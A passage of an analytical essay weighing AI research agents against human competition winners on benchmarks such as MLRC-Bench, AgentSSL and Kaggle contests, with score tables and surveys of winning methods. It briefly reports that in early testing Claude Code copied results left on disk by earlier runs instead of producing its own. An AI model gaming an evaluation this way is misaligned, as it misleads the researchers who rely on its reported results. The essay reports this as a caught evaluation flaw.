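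The agent made four changes. It explained the decision margin, which is the predicted class's lead over its rivals, instead of the predicted class's score, as a standard method does. It averaged the explanation over many slightly noisy copies of the input, a 2017 technique called SmoothGrad. It also smoothed the result over time and set negative values to zero. Garikaparthi and colleagues describe the method as novel and complementary to the withheld one. The combination may well be unpublished, but at least one ingredient is a known method, and the main text doesn't divide the gain among the four changes. Agents proposed margin-based variants of the same technique in several runs, so the idea itself was not rare. According to the researchers, the winning attempt stood out because the agent kept track of its results, made targeted changes and recovered from errors.

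In other runs, agents gave very similar ideas different names. When the task was to teach a network new classes without erasing old ones, agents in more than 20 runs combined LoRA, a published add-on for adapting large networks, with a penalty for changing important weights.

The researchers also told the agent the core idea of the withheld method. On the same class-learning problem, the agent implemented the idea faithfully but still scored below the earlier methods. On a reinforcement learning problem, it described the idea correctly, but its program never generated any of the artificial training data that the method depends on, and it scored under 2% of the human result. Being told the idea was not enough for the agent to do well, as was also the case when Zhang and colleagues gave ideas to GPT-4o.

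Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 had similar trouble. The closest result was Claude Code's 98.5% of the human score on the class-learning problem, where the strongest earlier method reaches about 98.8%. During early testing on the time-series problem, Claude Code copied results that previous runs had left on disk. The researchers caught this and isolated the workspaces for the final runs, but the incident shows that a claimed discovery can have a simpler explanation than tuning.

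### Using data without labels

Most of the starting programs in these studies learn only from labelled examples. In many fields labels are expensive and unlabelled data is plentiful, so an agent might do better by using both. *AgentSSL* (Lin, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can use unlabelled data for image classification. The agent started with a supervised program, a few labelled images per class and a much larger unlabelled set. The task itself calls for learning from both kinds of data, known as semi-supervised learning, so the experiment can't show whether an agent would think of using unlabelled data unprompted.

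The human baselines were five published semi-supervised methods and a purely supervised one. The table shows the agents' lead over the best of these, in percentage points of accuracy, on six datasets with two label counts each.

| Dataset | Labels per class | Lead with fewer labels | Lead with more labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 3 or 6 | +2.9 | +0.8 |
| Scenes | 3 or 6 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Satellite images | 1 or 2 | +3.7 | −6.0 |
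| Eye disease | 40 or 80 | +21.8 | +19.1 |
| Counting objects | 10 or 20 | +5.1 | −13.9 |
| Driving | 5 or 10 | +8.2 | +7.8 |

Agents won in 8 of the 12 settings, though on every dataset their lead shrank or their deficit grew as the number of labels increased. Lin and colleagues report that the agents' programs combined and adapted established techniques, so the wins count as uses of known methods, except where an adaptation was substantial enough to be new. In three of the four settings with the largest leads, the purely supervised method had beaten all five published semi-supervised ones, so the unlabelled data had not helped the human methods. The agents' wins there may likewise have come mainly from better use of the labels.

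The largest gains in the study, on eye-disease photographs, could have come from a program that labels every eye healthy. In the public collection that this kind of benchmark normally uses, about 73% of the photographs show healthy eyes. If the test set here has the same mix, such a program would get about 73% right, and the agents' best programs got 72.5% and 73.5%. Accuracy averaged over the classes would show whether this happened.

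This could happen because the table gives the score of the best program in each pool as judged by the test labels, which nobody would have in practice. When the researchers instead chose programs by the signal the agent had used during its search, performance dropped by as much as 47%. As in the MLE-bench searches, the agents could not reliably pick out the best programs they had written. Extra labels were sometimes more useful for choosing between programs than for training them.

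## How much human winners owe to tuning, ensembling and new algorithms

Most of the agents described so far raised their scores by tuning, adopting published methods and averaging models. If a typical Kaggle winner also picks a well-known network, tunes it carefully and averages it with dozens of others, then the agents are using what works in these contests, and their habits are poor evidence that they lack ideas. The strength of this argument depends on how often human winners needed a new algorithm.

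### Typical winners on Kaggle

In *What wins data competitions?*, Bull picks out the main lessons of the 2023 edition of ML Contests' yearly report on how people win machine learning competitions. Bull, who co-founded DrivenData, which runs such competitions, writes that competitors don't train networks from scratch, do custom pretraining or use novel architectures. He thinks limits on time and computing power explain the absence of new architectures. Winners who work with images or text start from networks that other people have trained, most often EfficientNet for images. For most other data, Bull recommends starting with LightGBM or XGBoost, which appear across the winning solutions.

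EfficientNet and LightGBM also made up 43% of o3's first drafts in AIDE. People and agents may choose the same models because those models suit the contests. But o3 was probably also trained on many winners' write-ups, so it might suggest EfficientNet whether or not that model suits the problem. Old Kaggle contests can't separate these explanations, because the solutions to most of them are public.

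Two tallies of write-ups also show winners building on published models. *LLM analysis of winning solutions*, from prog.world, describes one in which GPT-4 extracted the methods from Kaggle winners' descriptions. Boosted trees became less common as Kaggle held more image and text contests, then recovered in 2022, when entrants began to combine them with transformers. *Secret Ingredients Found in Kaggle Competitions from 2021 to 2023*, by sblaizerwize, summarizes the other, for which Liliana Badillo and Salomon Marquez read 27 write-ups from nine text contests. They credit the winners' gains to four widely used concepts, including pseudo-labelling (training on a model's own predictions for unlabelled data) and the choice of model architecture. Like the counts from agents' logs, these tallies show what winners used but not which part decided the result.

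NVIDIA's *Grandmaster Pro Tip* describes an extreme case of ensembling. In April 2025 Chris Deotte won a Kaggle Playground contest on predicting podcast listening time by combining 75 models selected from 500 experiments. A second layer of models learned from the first layer's predictions, and the final answer was the average of the second layer's predictions. Under the definitions used here, this is ensembling on top of known methods. NVIDIA sells the processors and supplies the software that make so many experiments practical, so it has a reason to publicise this kind of win.

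The top three entries in BirdCLEF 2025, a contest on recognising animals by their sounds, were very similar. All three relied on convolutional networks, pseudo-labelling, outside data, heavy augmentation, and smoothing or averaging of predictions, according to Benhamou's *BirdCLEF 2025 solutions review*. He thinks the winner probably had a stronger self-training loop and a better engineered prediction stage, though he says part of his account is inference.

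### Neutrinos and puzzles

Bull's list fits contests on ordinary photographs and text better than contests on unusual data. IceCube, a detector buried in the Antarctic ice, records faint flashes of light from passing neutrinos, and a 2023 Kaggle contest asked entrants to work out the direction each neutrino came from. The Technical University of Munich's *results of kaggle competition icecube neutrinos in deep ice* reports that all three top entries used transformers. The transformers were new to IceCube data and clearly beat earlier machine learning methods there.

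The transformer is a known method in that contest by the definition used here, as focal loss is in rainfall forecasting. Any parts that the teams reworked for neutrino data could still count as new. The contest appears to be one of MLE-bench's 75, so an agent that picks a transformer there today may do so only because its training data showed that transformers won.

The evidence from the 2025 ARC Prize contest, in which solvers must infer a rule from a few coloured grids, is more mixed. The winning team combined an improved version of a method from a rival team, the ARChitects, with parts based on TRM, a small published network, and trained on synthetic puzzles. It solved about 24% of the test. The ARChitects came second with a new system, a language model that fills in the grid and then repeatedly refines its answer. Third place went to a heavily engineered pipeline with "some new pretraining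 tricks".

The ARChitects' system probably has the best claim to being a new algorithm, since it improved a great deal on the team's 2024 entry. It still lost to an ensemble that was built partly on the team's older idea and needed it to win.

### What averaging was worth to one team

Write-ups seldom report how much each part of a solution contributed, but superyin37 published separate scores for the four models in a silver-medal entry that finished 53rd of 1,858. The contest asked entrants to identify a pupil's misconception from the pupil's answer to a mathematics question and written explanation. The entry was a weighted combination of predictions from four published language models, each fine-tuned on the contest data.

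| Model | Validation score | Final hidden test score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.944 | 0.942 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.942 | 0.944 |
| Hunyuan-7B | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| All four combined | 0.948 | 0.946 |

The ensemble beat the best single model by 0.003 on validation data but by only 0.001 on the hidden test, and because of rounding the true test lead could be anywhere between zero and 0.002. Estimating ensembling's share of the gain from the validation log would therefore have made it about three times too large, an error that also affects agents' logs. Nearly all of the performance here came from choosing the best known model and training it properly, although a gain of 0.001 can still move an entry several places on a crowded leaderboard.

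### How scoring affects the choice

Contest rules encourage people to work this way. A leaderboard ranks entries by one number and gives no credit for originality. In the IceCube contest, $40,000 of the $50,000 in prizes went to the top three places, $5,000 to the best write-ups and $5,000 to a team that shared its work early. Prizes for sharing also spread good solutions, so people have less reason to start from scratch. In *NeurIPS - Ariel Data Challenge 2025 Review*, horikitasaku describes reaching the gold-medal range early in the contest by merging and restructuring the previous year's top solutions.

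A deadline makes the incentive stronger. Suppose an entrant with a score of 0.940 has two weeks left. Tuning and averaging will certainly raise the score to 0.944, while a new method has a 20% chance of reaching 0.950 and otherwise adds nothing. If a medal requires 0.943, tuning guarantees it. If only first place matters and the leader has 0.948, the new method is the better choice because tuning can't close the gap.

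Medal rates on MLE-bench therefore reward the cautious choice, and the reply about human habits is strongest there. The reply is weaker for MLRC-Bench, which compares the best of eight trials with the top human entry. Eight independent attempts at the risky method would succeed at least once 83% of the time. But the agent in each trial doesn't know about the other seven, so it can't take them into account when choosing a method.

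Some direct evidence also suggests that tuning was not the best response to the scoring. When Zhong and colleagues steered Opus 4.6 away from tuning, its mean gain rose. If tuning had been what the metric rewarded most, the gain should have fallen. Their instructions also changed other things, so this evidence is not conclusive.

### What winners did in 80 biomedical contests

The broadest evidence on human winners comes from *Why is the winner the best?* (Eisenmann, Reinke and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed entrants, organisers and winners of all 80 competitions held at two biomedical imaging conferences in 2021. Typical tasks included outlining tumours in scans and tracking cells.

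Entrants mostly built on existing work. The most common way to develop a method, at 42%, was to modify published work found in the literature. Of those who used deep learning, 45% listed choosing an existing architecture among their most time-consuming tasks, compared with 25% for trying existing loss functions and 22% for ensembling. The median entrant spent 80 working hours.

Half the final entries were a single model, and 44% were ensembles, typically of five models. Winners averaged models trained from different random starting points 5.6 times as often as other entrants, and they combined different kinds of model 2.5 times as often. This fits the view that ensembling wins contests, but the first survey reached only 22 winners. Eisenmann and colleagues found eight characteristics that separated winners from the rest at the 5% significance threshold, but none remained significant after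 correction for the number of tests. With more than a hundred characteristics, around five would pass by chance.

Winners said that analysing failures, knowing the state of the art and designing the method around the contest's metric mattered most. They spent 10% of their time analysing failures, compared with 5% for other entrants. Several mentioned careful internal validation as a key to success, and one piece of advice was to prefer mature architectures to fashionable new ones.

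Organisers, by contrast, judged that 43% of the winning algorithms exceeded the state of the art and that 11% solved the underlying problem. When asked where progress had come from, 32% of organisers named new architectures or combinations of architectures, 17% named a new formulation of the training objective, such as a new loss, and 14% named new augmentation strategies.

The 43% is probably an upper limit on how often a new algorithm beat everything published, since better tuning or a larger ensemble can also set a record. The 32% includes both new designs and new combinations of old ones, and the definition used here might class those combinations as known. Organisers also have some interest in reporting that their contests led to progress. Several of them added that simple algorithms such as U-Net and nnU-Net, a version of U-Net that configures itself for each dataset, kept beating complicated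 ones. Fabian Isensee, nnU-Net's lead developer, co-wrote the paper, but the remark came from the organisers.

Even on a generous reading, more than half of these contests had no winner that beat the published state of the art. A fair share may still have needed something new, and that share would be well above what Bull describes for commercial contests.

### Machine unlearning, by people and by an agent

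The 2023 unlearning contest is one of the seven in MLRC-Bench, so it allows a direct comparison. Nearly 1,200 teams took part. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes "novel, imaginative solutions" and reports that the top entries surpassed existing algorithms.

That finding holds under the organisers' own evaluation, which measures both forgetting and the model's remaining usefulness. Entrants could tune their methods to this measure throughout the contest, whereas researchers designed the older algorithms with other tests in mind, so some of the lead could come from tuning. Later researchers still treat the entries as methods in their own right. *Deep Unlearn* (2024), a benchmark of unlearning algorithms, cites the write-ups of six of the top seven teams. *When unlearning is free* (2025) reruns the top three, which differ in how they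 use the data to be forgotten and the data to be kept.

The rerun needed a separate search over learning rates and training lengths for each of the three methods. This suggests that the settings that work for a winning idea in one case may not work in another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two-phase program for the same task may have failed for lack of such a search.

On the evidence available, the top human entries probably include new algorithms, or at least substantially changed versions of published ideas. The agent's program is a known method with untested settings. This task seems to have needed a new method more than the rainfall task did. The agents' shortfall here is some evidence about their research ability, because copying published methods would not have been enough to match the winners.

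The comparison favors the humans, though, because their score is the best of almost 1,200 teams, while the agent's is the best of eight trials. If both groups had the same ability and their scores followed a bell curve, the best of 1,200 would lie about 3.3 standard deviations above the average and the best of eight about 1.4. A typical human team may not have had a new idea that worked either.

### Agents on the contests' own leaderboards

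*KompeteAI* (2025), which introduces a competing agent and benchmark, criticises MLE-bench for comparing scores on data split off from the training set with ranks from the original hidden test. A difference of a few points between scores on the two sets could move an entry across a medal threshold.

*AI Agents in Data Science Competitions*, by Clark, a data scientist at DrivenData, presumably avoids this problem because DrivenData runs its own contests. Clark gave Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 Codex 24 hours on one mid-range consumer graphics processor, without any data science advice. The contests covered animals in wildlife photographs, a survey on flu vaccination, and recordings of young children's reading exercises. The percentages work like MLRC-Bench scores.

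| Contest (entrants) | Agent | Rank, final choice | Rank, best attempt | Progress to first, final choice | Progress to first, best attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs (573) | Claude | 51 | 20 | 45% | 60% |
| | Codex | 20 | 11 | 62% | 75% |
| Flu vaccination (2,277) | Claude | 251 | 251 | 93% | 93% |
| | Codex | 297 | 297 | 92% | 92% |
| Children's reading (37) | Claude | 33 | 19 | −25% | 42% |
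| | Codex | 19 | 12 | 46% | 52% |

In the flu contest, Claude closed 93% of the gap to the winner but finished 251st. The 250 entrants ahead of it all scored within the remaining 7%, and tuning, averaging and luck could easily account for most of their order. The agents were much further from the top in the reading contest, the only one of the three with prize money.

Clark ranked the agents by score and did not categorize the techniques that agents or humans used, but he describes habits that lowered the agents' rankings. They rarely started a training run longer than 15 minutes, while top competitors sometimes train for days. On the wildlife contest, Claude planned to validate on five different splits of the data but used only one. It submitted a solution that ranked 31 places below its best. When Codex had nine days instead of 24 hours on the reading contest, it rose from 12th to 7th and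 from 52% to 66% of the winner's progress.

These are weaknesses in engineering, and the biomedical winners partly credited their success to careful validation. An agent can therefore fall short of a human winner who used no new algorithm. Clark thinks top entrants have expertise they can't fully explain, and that would include judgement about when a long run is worthwhile.

Human winners are also becoming harder to compare with agents, because some now use agents themselves. According to NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding*, three agents wrote more than 600,000 lines of code and ran 850 experiments for a first-place entry in a Playground contest in March 2026. Deotte's win eleven months earlier had taken 500 experiments. Part of the gap between people and agents on recent leaderboards is now between people who use agents well and agents working alone.

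### A tuning-only test for winning entries

Zhong and colleagues restricted an agent to tuning. Researchers could run a similar test on human winners by taking a winning entry, replacing its new component with the best published alternative, tuning the result as thoroughly as the winner did and entering it again. If it still came first, the new component wasn't needed to win. The four scores from superyin37 come close to this test for ensembling, but they don't separate the effect of the choice of model from the effect of its tuning.

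Eisenmann and colleagues chose surveys over ablations because removing components shows nothing about an entrant's strategy, covers only a few aspects of a solution and uses a lot of energy. The energy use seems manageable for a modest study. The median entrant in their survey used 267 GPU hours to develop a method, including failed attempts. At that rate, developing a tuning-only rival to the entry of each of the 38 winners who answered their later survey would take about 10,000 GPU hours, less than a twentieth of the 264,000 that Audran-Reiss and colleagues used for agents' runs.
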